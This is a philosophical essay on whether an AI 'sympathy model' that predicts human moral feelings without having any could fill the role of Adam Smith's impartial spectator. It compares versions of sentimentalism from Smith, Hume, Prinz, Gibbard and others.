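# Whether an artificial system without sentiments can take the impartial spectator's place

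## The impartial spectator and the three jobs it does

The impartial spectator is an imagined onlooker that Adam Smith introduced in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) to explain how people judge conduct, including their own. The onlooker knows the facts and has no personal stake in the situation, but responds with ordinary human feelings. In Smith's account, a person acts well if such an onlooker would share the feelings behind the action, and badly if not.

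The theory is a form of sentimentalism, the view that morality or moral judgment depends on emotions or feelings. In the last part of the book, Smith compares self-love, reason and sentiment as possible sources of moral approval. He gives reason a large role, since people use it to draw general moral rules from many particular cases. But he thinks the first perceptions of right and wrong, on which those rules are based, come from "immediate sense and feeling". Before discussing the three sources, however, he says that the choice among them has no practical consequences and is "a mere matter of philosophical curiosity". That was reasonable in 1759, when every judge people could consult had human feelings.

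Suppose people can consult an artificial system that accurately predicts what an informed and disinterested person would feel about a case, but that feels nothing itself. Such a system is a sympathy model, and the question is whether it can take the spectator's place. A "sentiment" can be a feeling that someone has at the moment or a standing disposition to have such feelings. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for the next patient, yet she keeps the disposition and will feel for her patients again after a night's sleep. A sympathy model has neither the feelings nor the disposition, though it may know a great deal about the emotions of others. Whether any existing system fits this description is a separate question.

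### Imagining the other person's place

The example used throughout is a manager who mocks a clerk in front of the whole office. The clerk feels resentment at a strength of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Disinterested people who learn what happened and imagine themselves in the clerk's place feel it at a strength of 5. The numbers are invented for illustration, as Smith puts no figures on the passions.

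Smith starts from the premise that nobody has direct access to another person's feelings. Even when our brother is on the rack, "our senses will never inform us of what he suffers". We can form an idea of it only by imagining what we would feel in the same situation. Imagining being in pain then excites some degree of the emotion that real pain would, and more of it when the imagining is vivid. So the onlooker first pictures the clerk's situation and then feels something because of the picture. Smith calls the result sympathy, and he uses the word for sharing any passion, including joy, gratitude and resentment, as well as pity.

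These two steps come so close together in a human being that they look like one. The sympathy model differs from the spectator here because it represents the clerk's situation, and what people would feel in it, without being moved.

Sympathy in this sense responds to the situation more than to the other person's display of feeling. Smith gives several examples. Onlookers tend to side against an enraged stranger until they learn what provoked him. People blush for a rude man who is not embarrassed at all. They pity someone who has lost his reason, even if he laughs and sings, and they pity the dead, who feel nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* contrasts this "projective" account, on which the onlooker works out a feeling of his own from the circumstances, with the "contagion" account of Smith's friend and fellow sentimentalist David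 Hume, on which one person normally catches what another actually feels. The difference matters for judgment because onlookers who simply caught the clerk's resentment would have only a copy of it, perhaps a weaker one, and nothing to measure it against. A device that only read the clerk's face and rated his resentment an 8 would fail as a spectator for the same reason.

Anyone who imagines being in another person's place has to settle how much of himself to take along. To grieve with a man who has lost his only son, Smith imagines being the father, rather than being himself with a son who died, and so changes "persons and characters" as well as circumstances. Yet to pity a man who has lost his reason, the onlooker has to keep his own reason while imagining its loss. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, points out that this choice can completely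 change the resulting feeling, and that Smith prefers cataloguing the peculiarities of sympathy to giving general principles for it. In the clerk's case, imagining the scene as a nervous junior on probation will yield a higher figure than imagining it as someone with twenty years' standing and another job offer. People mostly make this choice without noticing, but whoever builds a sympathy model has to make it deliberately or let it depend on the training data.

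Smith observes that an onlooker's feeling nearly always falls short of the sufferer's, as 5 falls short of 8, because the onlooker keeps remembering that he himself is safe. The sufferer knows this and wants others to share his feeling, so he lowers it to a level they can reach. He does this by imagining how his trouble looks to people who are not in it, just as they imagine being in his place. The two feelings never become identical, but they can come close enough for people to live together.

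### Approval, and the two feelings in it

Once the onlooker has a feeling of his own, he compares it with the other person's. Smith holds that approving of someone's passion as suited to its object is the same thing as observing that one entirely sympathizes with it, just as approving of another man's opinion is finding that one shares it. Disapproval grows with the disproportion between the two feelings. The onlookers, whose resentment is at 5, therefore go along with the clerk's up to that point and find the last three points excessive. Had he brought it down to 5, they would have approved entirely. Too little resentment is also a mismatch, so a clerk who felt nothing at all might strike them as lacking self-respect.

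Hume asked how approval can consist in sympathy, since approval is always pleasant and sharing someone's grief or resentment is not. Smith answered in a footnote that approval involves two things. One is the shared passion itself, which may be agreeable or disagreeable. The other is the emotion that arises when the spectator sees that his passion and the other person's match. Smith says approval properly consists in this second emotion, which is "always agreeable and delightful". He adds that two musical notes may each sound harsh alone and still please when heard in concord. An onlooker who shares the clerk's resentment at 5 finds that feeling unpleasant, but she is pleased to see that the clerk has calmed down to 5 too.

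The reply is a good one, and it adds a third part to approval. Between the two feelings, the spectator observes that his own passion agrees with the other person's. A sympathy model can make something like this observation: it predicts 5 for the onlookers, takes in the clerk's 8, and calculates a difference of 3. It has neither of the feelings. A reader who thinks the observation is the essential part of approval will be optimistic about the model, but one who takes the footnote literally will not, because there approval *is* the pleasant emotion.

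Smith's text gives some support to both. He writes that each person judges a faculty in others by the same faculty in himself, "of your resentment by my resentment", and has no other way of judging it. This seems to count against a judge with no resentment. But Smith also allows people to approve out of "conditional sympathy", the sympathy they know they would feel if they gave the case their full attention.

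### Propriety and merit

So far the onlookers have judged only the clerk. To judge the manager, they need two more concepts, propriety and merit. Smith considers the feeling behind any action in relation to its cause and its effects. Propriety is the fit between the feeling and the situation that prompted it. An action has merit if it deserves reward, or demerit if it deserves punishment, because of the good or harm that the feeling aims at or tends to produce.

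Onlookers judge the propriety of the manager's action by imagining themselves in his place. If he mocked the clerk to amuse a few favorites, they do not share that wish, and they disapprove. To judge what his action deserves, they imagine themselves in the clerk's place and see whether they share the clerk's resentment. In Smith's analysis, the sense of demerit therefore combines a direct antipathy to the feelings of the person who acted with an indirect sympathy with the resentment of the person who suffered. The sense of merit combines a direct sympathy with the feelings of the person who acted and an indirect sympathy with the gratitude of the person who benefited.

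The two parts are linked, because the onlookers share the clerk's resentment only if they have already rejected the manager's motives. If the manager instead shouts at the clerk in front of everyone to stop him from wiring a client's savings to a swindler, the clerk may be just as humiliated, and his resentment may still stand at 8. But onlookers who go along with the manager's motive will have, in Smith's words, "no sort of sympathy" with the resentment, though they may be sorry for the clerk's distress. Their figure drops from 5 to about 0. Gratitude works similarly. Someone who gives away an estate because the recipient happens to share his name confers an enormous benefit, but onlookers feel that the recipient owes him rather little.

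A sympathy model that only estimated how much an event hurts would miss all this. To predict how far disinterested people go along with the clerk, the model would first have to predict how they respond to the manager. How far they go along with the clerk also affects what the clerk may fairly demand. Smith admires the resentment that seeks no greater punishment than "what every indifferent person would rejoice to see executed". The clerk at 8 might want the manager dismissed, while the onlookers at 5 might settle for a public apology.

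### From actual onlookers to an impartial one

Real onlookers are often poor judges. Some of the clerk's colleagues fear the manager, one has wanted the clerk's desk for years, and another walked in halfway through. In the third part of his book, *Of the Foundation of our Judgments concerning our own Sentiments and Conduct*, Smith traces how people first depend on such audiences and then come to look past them. Someone who grew up alone would no more think about the propriety of his feelings than about the beauty of his face, since he would have no mirror for either. Other people's reactions are the first mirror he gets. But people soon want to deserve approval as well as to receive it. Someone who praises us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person". And a litigant who has bribed all the judges may win unanimously without gaining any assurance that he was in the right.

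The wish to deserve approval is satisfied by the thought that a well-informed person with no connection to either side *would* approve, even if nobody ever does. Smith describes this as an appeal from the "man without" to a higher court, the "man within". To examine his own conduct, a person divides himself into a judge and the person judged, and tries to see what he did from the judge's position. The clerk does this when he asks himself that evening whether he overreacted.

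In Sayre-McCord's *Sentiments and Spectators*, a separate essay on Smith's theory, the spectator only has to understand the situation, feelings and intentions of the people involved and have no personal stake. Smith's spectator keeps some very human quirks of feeling and is not an all-knowing "ideal observer" like the one the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Scholars still dispute how idealized the spectator is. Daniel Klein, Nicholas Swanson and Jeffrey Young argued in 2025 that its verdicts rest on God or something God-like, and an invited reply, *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer*, defends a spectator with the limits of human imagination.

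Smith sometimes calls the spectator "indifferent", by which he means that the spectator favors neither side. As Sayre-McCord puts it, "Being indifferent is being unbiased, not being insensitive." The spectator must be able to feel resentment on the clerk's behalf, and equally on the manager's if the facts support it. A system without feelings has no grudge against either man, but it also can't feel the resentment that a grudge would distort. Its lack of feeling removes one source of bias, but doesn't make it better than a human at meeting Smith's requirement of impartiality.

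### Setting the standard, making the judgment, reporting the verdict

"The spectator's place" covers three different jobs, and the case for giving a system the job changes from one to the next.

The first job is to set the standard, so that the spectator's responses fix what is right. Sayre-McCord explains this by a comparison with color. On a familiar account, to be blue is just to look a certain way to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Smith likewise locates the measure of conduct in "the sympathetic feelings of the impartial and well informed spectator". So if informed, disinterested people would reach 5 in the clerk's case, their response makes 5 the proper amount of resentment, rather than estimating an amount fixed by something else. A system without sentiments has no feelings that could fix the amount, so on Smith's theory it cannot do this job, however accurate its predictions.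 Someone who rejects sentimentalism may reply that the standard lies elsewhere, perhaps in reason, but in that case the human spectator doesn't set it either.

Sayre-McCord also notes that the comparison with color is imperfect in one respect. A standard for color has no color, but people can ask whether a moral standard is itself morally good. Smith's teacher Francis Hutcheson thought the question absurd. Smith replied that if a man cheered at a cruel and undeserved execution, anybody watching would call his approval vicious and would not excuse it as they would unusual eyesight.

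Making the judgment is a different job. A colleague who dislikes the clerk may feel approval as she laughs along with the manager, and still conclude that the mockery was wrong. Sayre-McCord distinguishes feeling approval from judging that something deserves it. A judgment that conduct deserves approval is correct if and only if the conduct would win approval from the appropriate point of view, and a person can reach that judgment without perfectly occupying that point of view at the time. The judge therefore need not be the spectator, but it doesn't follow that a judge who has never resented anything could do the job. Such a judge might compare an 8 with a 5 correctly and still not grasp what is wrong with humiliating someone. Whether it could do the job is an open question, which depends on which version of sentimentalism is true and on what it takes to understand the word "wrong".

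The third job is reporting the verdict, which means telling someone else what the standard implies for a case. A colorimeter does this for color without seeing anything, and paint manufacturers rely on it because its readings agree with what normal viewers see. Suppose the company's grievance officer uses a sympathy model to predict how much resentment fair-minded people would share with the clerk, and the model outputs 5. The truth of that answer depends only on whether they would reach 5. Felt emotion would matter only indirectly, if it turned out that no system could predict such responses well without having some of its own.

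In practice, the last two jobs can merge without anyone deciding to merge them. A grievance officer who reads the 5, talks to both men and then orders an apology has made the judgment herself, with the help of an instrument. If the company instead connects the model's output directly to a schedule of penalties, nobody else judges the case, and the system takes the judge's place whether or not it is fit to judge.

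## Which forms of sentimentalism require the judge to feel

Sentimentalists disagree about what depends on feeling, and whether a sympathy model can judge depends on which of them is right. Antti Kauppinen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), distinguishes forms of sentimentalism by four questions: why people think that the manager did wrong; what that thought consists in; what, if anything, makes it true; and how people know that it is true. A sentimentalist can appeal to feeling in answering any one of these questions but not the others. For instance, someone may hold that anger explains why people condemn the manager, but that the condemnation is an ordinary belief about a fact that has nothing to do with anger.

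Kauppinen uses "sentiment" for desires and plans as well as emotions, so a theory can count as sentimentalist without mentioning anything that anybody feels. For each version of sentimentalism, it therefore matters whose sentiments it requires and whether that person has to feel them.

### Judgments that consist of feelings

In the simplest version of sentimentalism, to judge that the manager did wrong is to feel a certain displeasure at what he did. Readers often find this view in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, where Hume argues that we call a character good or evil because of the feeling it causes when we consider it without regard to our own interest. If this view is right, a system that feels nothing makes no moral judgments, however good its predictions are. But then the nurse at the end of her double shift also makes none while she is numb. That is hard to believe, because she could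 hear about what the manager did, feel nothing, and still sincerely call it a disgrace.

It is doubtful that Hume held this view. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he writes that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that "you have a feeling or sentiment of blame" when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes the judgment a report about the speaker, a view philosophers call speaker subjectivism. In *Smith contra Slote*, Frazer lists several other theories of moral language that commentators have found in Hume, and suspects that Hume had no such theory because he was doing psychology.

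According to speaker subjectivism, "that was wrong" means "I disapprove of that". Any such statement by the sympathy model is therefore false, because the model disapproves of nothing. Its statement that the grievance officer disapproves can still be true. The standard objection to speaker subjectivism is that it makes disagreement disappear. If Ann sincerely says that eating people is wrong and Beth sincerely says that it isn't, each is describing her own attitude, and both are right. A sympathy model could certify both statements as true, but that wouldn't settle whether to eat people.

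The contemporary philosopher Michael Slote holds that approval and disapproval are themselves feelings, which an observer gets by empathy. A person who acts out of concern for others has a warm attitude toward them, and the warmth an observer catches from that person is approval. A person who is indifferent to others is cold, and the chill an observer catches from him is disapproval. A sympathy model can predict who would feel warm or chilled, but on Slote's theory it cannot approve or disapprove of anything.

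The theory has problems, which helps the case for the model. Frazer points out that people can coolly approve of someone who carefully follows trivial rules, while deliberate cruelty makes them furious. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that failing to empathize with someone is not the same as disapproving of him. Prinz and others also object that empathy is partial, and Kauppinen (2013) defends empathy against this objection in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*. According to Julia Driver, people with little empathy can still approve and disapprove.

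Even if Slote is right about approval, a judge without feelings might still be able to detect right and wrong. Slote wants approval to come before any judgment about rightness, so that it can help explain what "right" means. One way for feelings to do this is the reference-fixing view, which Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, compares to an account of heat. People first pick out heat by how it feels and then discover what it is, after which a thermometer can measure it. If the warmth of approval and the chill of disapproval only pick out what "right" and "wrong" refer to, a system that has never felt either could in principle detect the same property, although somebody would have had to feel them first.

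In Prinz's own theory, a sentiment is a standing disposition to feel emotions of blame or praise toward certain actions, such as anger when others do them and guilt when one does them oneself. A moral judgment is the emotion one feels when something activates that disposition. A colleague who hates to see juniors humiliated has the sentiment even when she is asleep, but she makes the judgment when the manager's joke makes her angry. Prinz also holds that an action is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapprobation toward it, so an undetected murder can be wrong even though nobody is reacting to it. Kauppinen objects that, for almost any action, somebody is disposed to disapprove of it and somebody else is disposed to approve, which would make it both wrong and right.

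Prinz requires a judge to have emotions, which he takes to be perceptions of changes in the body. The sympathy model has neither emotions nor a body, so its output could show only which actions a given group is disposed to condemn.

Prinz and Hanno Sauer argue from clinical and experimental evidence that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, replies that the evidence is also compatible with moral judgments being beliefs rather than emotions. The reply is logically sound, because two things can always occur together and still be different, as hearts and livers do in vertebrates.

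Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, raises a different problem. Suppose a hypnotist makes people feel disgust, and they then condemn something harmless. Jones thinks we can credit them with competence in moral concepts only if they would withdraw the verdict on learning that hypnosis fully explained it. Genuine moral judgments respond to reasons, unlike a bare flash of disgust. The sympathy model does rather well by this standard. For instance, it lowers its figure to about 0 when told that the manager was only trying to stop a swindle. Doing well here isn't enough to make the model a judge, but a standard of this kind doesn't exclude it for lacking feelings.

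### Attitudes and accepted norms

Expressivists hold that saying "that was wrong" expresses disapproval the way saying "the sun is shining" expresses a belief. The speaker doesn't report having the disapproval, just as someone who says the sun is shining doesn't report having a belief. This avoids the trouble with Ann and Beth, because their attitudes clash, as they would if one wanted the window open and the other wanted it shut.

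A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson developed an early form of the view in the 1930s and 1940s, and Ayer spoke of a special ethical feeling. But moral thoughts don't seem to share a single feeling. Condemning a false expense claim hardly feels like condemning torture, and may involve little feeling at all. Later expressivists therefore identify the attitude by what it does. For Simon Blackburn, someone who disapproves of polluting wants not to pollute, applauds others who are averse to it, dislikes those who aren't, and would rather not be tempted herself. She can have all these attitudes while her mind is on something else. The sympathy model has none of them, because it predicts that people would resent what the manager did but doesn't prefer that he stop.

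Allan Gibbard's version reintroduces emotions in a different role. On his account, thinking that the manager did wrong means thinking that it makes sense for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him, unless he has an excuse such as ignorance. Thinking that a feeling makes sense means accepting norms that permit it. Accepting a norm means having a tendency to act and feel in certain ways, and being prepared to avow that tendency when people discuss what to do.

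Gibbard's original account suggests that a person must be able to feel resentment to accept norms for it, because accepting a norm includes a tendency to feel as it directs. His later work treats normative thoughts as plans, including plans for situations the planner will never be in. A woman who has never been to sea can have a firm plan for what to do as captain of a sinking ship. By the same reasoning, a system that never resents anything might have a plan for what to feel if it were the clerk. Planning a feeling that one could never have is somewhat strange, but the woman could not carry out her plan as she is now either.

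Gibbard's judge must accept norms, and predicting which norms other people accept is not the same as accepting them. A historian may know exactly when an officer in 1800 would have thought himself obliged to fight a duel, without thinking that anybody should ever have fought one. The sympathy model is in the historian's position. To become a judge in Gibbard's sense, it would need to accept norms of its own, which is different from making better predictions and perhaps also from feeling.

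### Whether a judge must be moved

The best-known argument that moral judgments involve attitudes starts from motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment motivates the person who makes it. On the usual, weak form of this view, someone who thinks she ought to stop downloading pirated movies must have some motivation to stop, though laziness or the appeal of a new release may outweigh it. The second premise, the Humean theory of motivation, is that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. A driver who finds that his car won't start stops believing that it works, but he goes to a mechanic because he still wants it to work. If moral judgments motivate people and beliefs alone don't, a moral judgment must consist at least partly of something other than belief.

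The argument shows only that the judge must be motivated. A desire or a plan is enough for that, and people have many desires they don't feel at the time, such as the desire to file a tax return before the deadline. Concluding that the judge must also feel something requires another premise.

*Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues that if internalism is true, moral thought involves dispositions to act, and emotion must ground them. Every disposition needs something that underlies it, as the structure of glass underlies its tendency to shatter. This may well be how human beings work, but different things can underlie the same disposition. Dry biscuits also break easily, and their structure is very different from that of glass. To rule out every judge without feelings, one would have to show that only emotion could ground these dispositions.

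Suppose the company connects the sympathy model to a system that drafts messages for managers. The system rejects any draft that the model predicts fair-minded people would resent, even when this lowers its score on its task. Its verdicts now influence what it does, though nobody has given it feelings. The sympathy model on its own, which only outputs a number such as 5, would not satisfy even a weak internalist. A critic may object that the drafting system's aversion to insulting people belongs to its designers. The critic may be right, but that objection is about whose aversion it is, and it would still apply if the designers had found a way to install emotions as well.

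Some sentimentalists accept internalism only for certain kinds of moral thought. Kauppinen separates moral appearances, which are usually emotional and motivate us, from moral judgments, which are beliefs about the standards an ideal subject would endorse. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, although doing so seems wrong to him. On this account, a sympathy model could have the judgments without the appearances. That would not always be an advantage, since in Huck's case the appearance was right and the belief was wrong.

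### Facts about how spectators would respond

Other sentimentalists place the essential feelings in the spectator instead of the judge. *Response-Dependence*, a supplement to Kauppinen's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the general form of such views, on which an action has a moral property if and only if a certain subject would have a certain response to it in certain circumstances. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. The form is broad enough to include Kauppinen's deliberately absurd example, a theory on which the wrong actions are those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker when he got up.

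In Smith's version, the subject is an informed and impartial spectator, and the response to wrongs like the manager's is resentment on the victim's behalf. Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows everything, imagines everything vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth leaves open whether the observer's reaction is a feeling. A theorist may not specify the circumstances as "whatever it takes to get the right answer". If that were allowed, even being circular would count as response-dependent, because a perfect detector of circles in perfect conditions would always identify one.

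Suppose that wrongness just is the fact that such spectators would share the clerk's resentment. Then to judge the mockery wrong is to believe that they would share it, and a sympathy model predicts whether they would. The model estimates what Sayre-McCord calls the *approvable*. On this view, morality depends on sentiment as much as it does in Prinz's theory, but the judge doesn't need to feel any sentiment.

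A judge who only has beliefs about how an ideal spectator would react may not be motivated by them. Richard Joyce compares such beliefs with the belief that drunken Vikings would mock what one is about to do. Most people could believe that about the Vikings without being moved, so it is unclear why a belief about ideal spectators should move them. Kauppinen sketches a reply in the spirit of Smith. A person who believes that any impartial spectator would want her to do something is more coherent if she wants to do it than if she doesn't. But this reply assumes that she already accepts the spectator's authority. People who grew up wanting to deserve approval mostly do. A sympathy model can predict the reactions of both impartial spectators and drunken Vikings, but neither has authority for it.

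On some theories, when Ellen, a Presbyterian, thinks that stealing is wrong, she is thinking that stealing arouses disapproval in Presbyterians. A sociologist of religion could think the same thing without condemning stealing. Jamie Dreier regards this as an advantage, because the evaluation then comes from Ellen's identification with Presbyterians and requires no special moral facts. Someone who agrees with him will say that the sympathy model is like the sociologist, except that it correctly represents what arouses disapproval in people generally, and that it also condemns nothing.

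The choice of spectators also affects how to build and maintain the model. C. D. Broad observed that if people came to approve of slavery, we would say they had become worse, not that slavery had become right. Some theorists respond by tying the standard to the sentiments people normally have now. A model of those sentiments would remain correct even if people changed, and retraining it on their later responses could make it less accurate. If the standard instead changes with people's sentiments, the model needs regular updates.

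Ideal spectators may also disagree. If half of them would feel resentment at level 3 in the clerk's case and the other half at level 7, the average is 5, a level none of them would feel. Richard Brandt raised the general problem in 1955, and it implies that the model sometimes has no fact to predict. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, adds that not every rational creature, or even every human, shares the same emotional nature, so the approach may lead to relativism. A sympathy model could predict human feelings very accurately without answering that objection.

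### Responses that fit

Many philosophers think that even a perfect prediction of whether informed people would resent the manager leaves open whether he deserves their resentment. John McDowell and David Wiggins therefore say that something of value *merits* a response rather than merely causing one. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call the wider view that evaluative concepts concern which responses are appropriate neo-sentimentalism. On this view, to think that something is shameful is to think that shame fits it. Sedgwick, in *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, similarly says that to judge an action wrong is to believe that guilt would be a fitting response, and explicitly distinguishes this from having a sentiment or a disposition to feel one.

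This seems to help the sympathy model, because a belief that resentment fits is still a belief. But the model's predictions might concern the wrong thing. D'Arms and Jacobson point out that people can have good reasons for or against a feeling that are unrelated to whether it fits. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, envy may fit, since she has something desirable that you lack, but feeling it may be mean or imprudent. Similarly, disinterested people might learn to keep their resentment low because it makes them miserable. That is a good reason to keep it low, but it doesn't show that the manager wronged the clerk any less. A model that simply predicted how much resentment they feel would treat their low resentment as evidence in the manager's favor.

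Whether the model can track fit depends, then, on what fit is. Kauppinen suggests that for Smith, a response fits when an informed, impartial spectator would endorse it. If so, whoever can predict what the spectator would endorse can also predict what fits, and this theory gives the same result for judging as the one about spectators' responses. McDowell and Wiggins don't think merit reduces to facts of this kind. They hold that a response and the property that merits it explain each other, and that no facts about who feels what, under any conditions, constitute merit.

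McDowell also places a condition on the judge. He writes that a virtuous person's conception of a situation is "not so much as possessed except by those whose wills are influenced appropriately". In McDowell's view, a colleague who knows that the clerk feels humiliated but has no inclination to step in does not see what a kind colleague sees. Strictly speaking, the condition concerns the will, so a motivated system might try to satisfy it without feelings. That would be difficult, because philosophers who think this way tend not to separate seeing, caring and feeling. The sympathy model has no will for the situation to influence, so it fails McDowell's condition even if it passes Sedgwick's.

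In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols argues that contemporary sentimentalists escape the objections to the early, simple theories by making moral judgment far too complex to be what people do every day. People who see a manager mocking a clerk don't usually stop to consider whether guilt would be warranted. A system without sentiments can readily apply that sort of test, so the theories on which it would most easily qualify as a judge may also be the ones that describe human judges least well.

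### Rules backed by feeling, and the origins of judgment

Nichols (2002) argues in *Norms with feeling* that telling moral rules from conventional ones requires both information about which actions are prohibited and an affective mechanism, which produces emotional reactions. Children say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hurting someone is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Nichols thinks they treat the rule against hurting people differently because it prohibits something that upsets them independently of the rule. In a review of Nichols's 2004 book *Sentimental Rules*, Levy gives the example of tax evasion, which is prohibited but doesn't strike people as especially wrong, because it provokes no strong feeling.

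On this account, emotions help determine which rules people have, but particular judgments concern the rules, so a person can apply a rule to a case without feeling any emotion at the time. This describes the tired nurse much better than the theory that judgments are present feelings. It also has a precedent in Smith, who thought that people make most of their moral judgments by general rules.

Nichols calls a rule affect-backed when it forbids a type of action that *we* independently react to with negative emotion. Whether a system without sentiments could use such rules depends on who "we" are. If "we" means people in general, the system only needs to know the rules and which of them people's feelings support. If every judge must have the reactions himself, knowing the rules is not enough. For humans, the evidence Nichols cites about psychopaths favors the second reading, since psychopaths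 seem to lack certain reactions even though they live among people who have them.

Nichols also argues that no set of emotions is the correct one. According to Blackford's commentary, published by the think tank IEET, Nichols imagines rational Martians who do not condemn torturing puppies because they lack the emotions that make humans revile it. In his view, the Martians are not making an intellectual mistake. Levy disagrees. He thinks that the puppy's own responses are enough to make the torture bad, and that human emotions help people notice this. If Levy is right, something other than feelings might also detect the badness. If Nichols is right, the sympathy model differs from the Martians only in that it can predict what humans would say about puppies, because reason alone does not favor the human answer.

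The weakest form of sentimentalism only explains how human beings come to make moral judgments. Jonathan Haidt holds that most of these judgments are quick intuitions caused by flashes of emotion, and that people usually find reasons afterward. Joshua May holds that they come mostly from quick and often unconscious reasoning. They disagree about human psychology, and neither answer settles what a different kind of judge would need. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, but a pocket calculator can add in tens without fingers. Fu (2023) goes further in *Do we have a unified moral faculty*, arguing that emotions are important to human moral cognition but do not ground it, and that machines can engage in moral cognition too.

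### From "morality depends on sentiment" to "each judge must feel"

If morality depends on sentiment, somebody must have sentiments, but the judge need not, unless a moral judgment consists of the judge's own feelings. Similarly, what a house is worth depends on what buyers want, but a surveyor who doesn't want a house can still value one. The table applies this distinction to a system that has no feelings and no disposition to have them.

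| Version | Setting the standard | Making the judgment | Reporting the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgment is a present feeling (a common reading of Hume) | No | No | Yes, as a report of what particular people feel |
| Approval is empathic warmth (Slote) | No | It cannot approve; it might detect rightness if feelings only fix what the word refers to | Yes |
| A judgment is an emotion that comes from a disposition to feel (Prinz) | No | No | Yes, for a specified group |
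| A judgment expresses an attitude or accepted norms (Blackburn, Gibbard) | Nobody's responses set it | Only if it has attitudes or norms of its own, perhaps unfelt | Yes, as a report of what others accept |
| An action is wrong if suitable spectators would disapprove (one reading of Smith) | No | Yes, if a true belief about them is enough | Yes |
| An action is wrong if disapproval is fitting (D'Arms and Jacobson, McDowell) | No; merit sets it | Yes, if a belief about fit is enough; McDowell also requires a will that responds | Only if its predictions track fit |
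| Feelings back the rules (Nichols) | No | It can apply rules; whether it needs reactions of its own is open | Yes |
| Emotion explains how humans came to judge (Haidt) | Not addressed | Not ruled out | Yes |

The inference holds fully for the feeling theory and for Prinz's theory. In Slote's theory, it holds for approval, though perhaps not for judgments of rightness. Blackburn's and Gibbard's theories support only a weaker conclusion, that each judge must have attitudes or accept norms. The sympathy model does not meet this requirement because it only predicts.

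The "No" in the first column is different because it doesn't depend on what a judgment consists of. A surveyor who doesn't want a house can still estimate house prices, but only because other people want houses. If nobody did, there would be no prices to estimate. Likewise, where spectators' responses determine what is right, a sympathy model can judge or report only by relying on the sentiments of others. If there were only sympathy models, they would have no sentiments to predict.

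## Approving without feeling in Smith and Hume

Smith defines approving of a passion as observing that one shares it. By that definition, a judge who shares nothing cannot approve of anything. But Smith soon admits that people sometimes "seem to approve without any sympathy or correspondence of sentiments". He describes two such cases, and his explanation of them is the best support in his book for a judge that never feels.

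### The joke and the bereaved stranger

In the first case, someone hears a joke in company and doesn't laugh, because he is in a solemn mood or thinking about something else. He still thinks the others' laughter is quite proper. He knows from experience what sort of joke usually makes him laugh, and he can tell that this is one. Smith chose a frivolous example because he thought that bad theories were less likely to have distorted people's judgments about jokes.

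In the second, a visibly distraught stranger passes in the street, and someone explains that he has just heard of his father's death. Smith thinks it impossible not to approve of the man's grief. Yet an onlooker may feel hardly any concern, "without any defect of humanity", perhaps because he knows neither the man nor his father, or because he is busy and does not take the time to picture what the man is going through. But the onlooker has learned that such a loss naturally causes such a degree of sorrow, and he knows that he would sincerely sympathize if he considered the man's situation "fully and in all its parts". Smith calls this conditional sympathy, and he holds that the onlooker's approval is based on his awareness of it.

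The passer-by would feel sorrow if he paid attention. Paying attention may not be enough for the man in the solemn mood, who can follow a joke without finding it funny, so he has to rely on how he usually responds to jokes. Smith therefore lets people approve based on feelings they would have if they paid more attention or were in a better mood.

The passer-by knows how much sorrow a father's death generally causes, and he knows that he would share the sorrow if he thought about it properly. A sympathy model can represent the first fact, but nothing like the second is true of it. Whether it can approve as the passer-by does depends on whether the second fact is essential to approval.

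### Rules learned from past feeling

Smith adds that general rules, which people derive from earlier experience, correct "the impropriety of our present emotions". He explains how people form these rules in a later chapter, *Of the Nature of Self-Deceit*. Some of the things others do shock them. Hearing everybody around them condemn the same things assures them that their reaction is proper, and they resolve never to behave like that themselves.

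For Smith, the feelings come before the rule. He imagines the first man ever to witness a murder. The victim had loved and trusted his killer, and with his last breath he complains more of the betrayal than of the wound. The witness detests what he sees without needing a rule against killing the innocent, and any such rule he forms later will rest on that detestation. Smith writes that people can form such rules in "no other way than by observing what actions actually and in fact excite" love, respect or horror.

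Once everyone accepts the rules, people cite them in arguments about complicated and doubtful cases. Smith thinks this practice misled several eminent authors into supposing that people make all moral judgments as a court does, by starting from a law and asking whether the case falls under it.

In *Rules Within or Without*, Bréban and Jaffro (2025) describe Smith's moral rules as summaries of spectators' past evaluations. They say the rules depend on those evaluations genetically but not epistemically. Somebody had to respond with feeling before a rule could exist, but a person who has the rule can apply it without consulting a real or imagined spectator. They conclude that Smith is a sentimentalist overall, although his account of rules is not obviously sentimentalist on its own.

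### Hume's corrected judgments

Hume's *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of the *Treatise*, dealt with a similar difficulty about twenty years before Smith's book. Hume derives moral approval from sympathy, and people sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers and more with their countrymen than with foreigners. Yet they give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England", so approval seems to come from something other than sympathy.

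Hume replies that the feelings do vary, but people don't base their verdicts on how they happen to feel. If everyone judged only from his own position, people would contradict one another all the time, and themselves whenever they moved. So they adopt "steady and general points of view". They do the same with beauty. A lovely face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less lovely, because everyone knows how it would look from nearby.

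Hume's moral example is a diligent servant, who may arouse more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does in the history books. The master doesn't conclude that the servant is more admirable, because he knows he would admire Brutus far more if Brutus were as close to him. People also blame a crime they read about in history as much as a recent one in their neighborhood. According to Hume, this *means* that they know from reflection that the old crime would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were as near.

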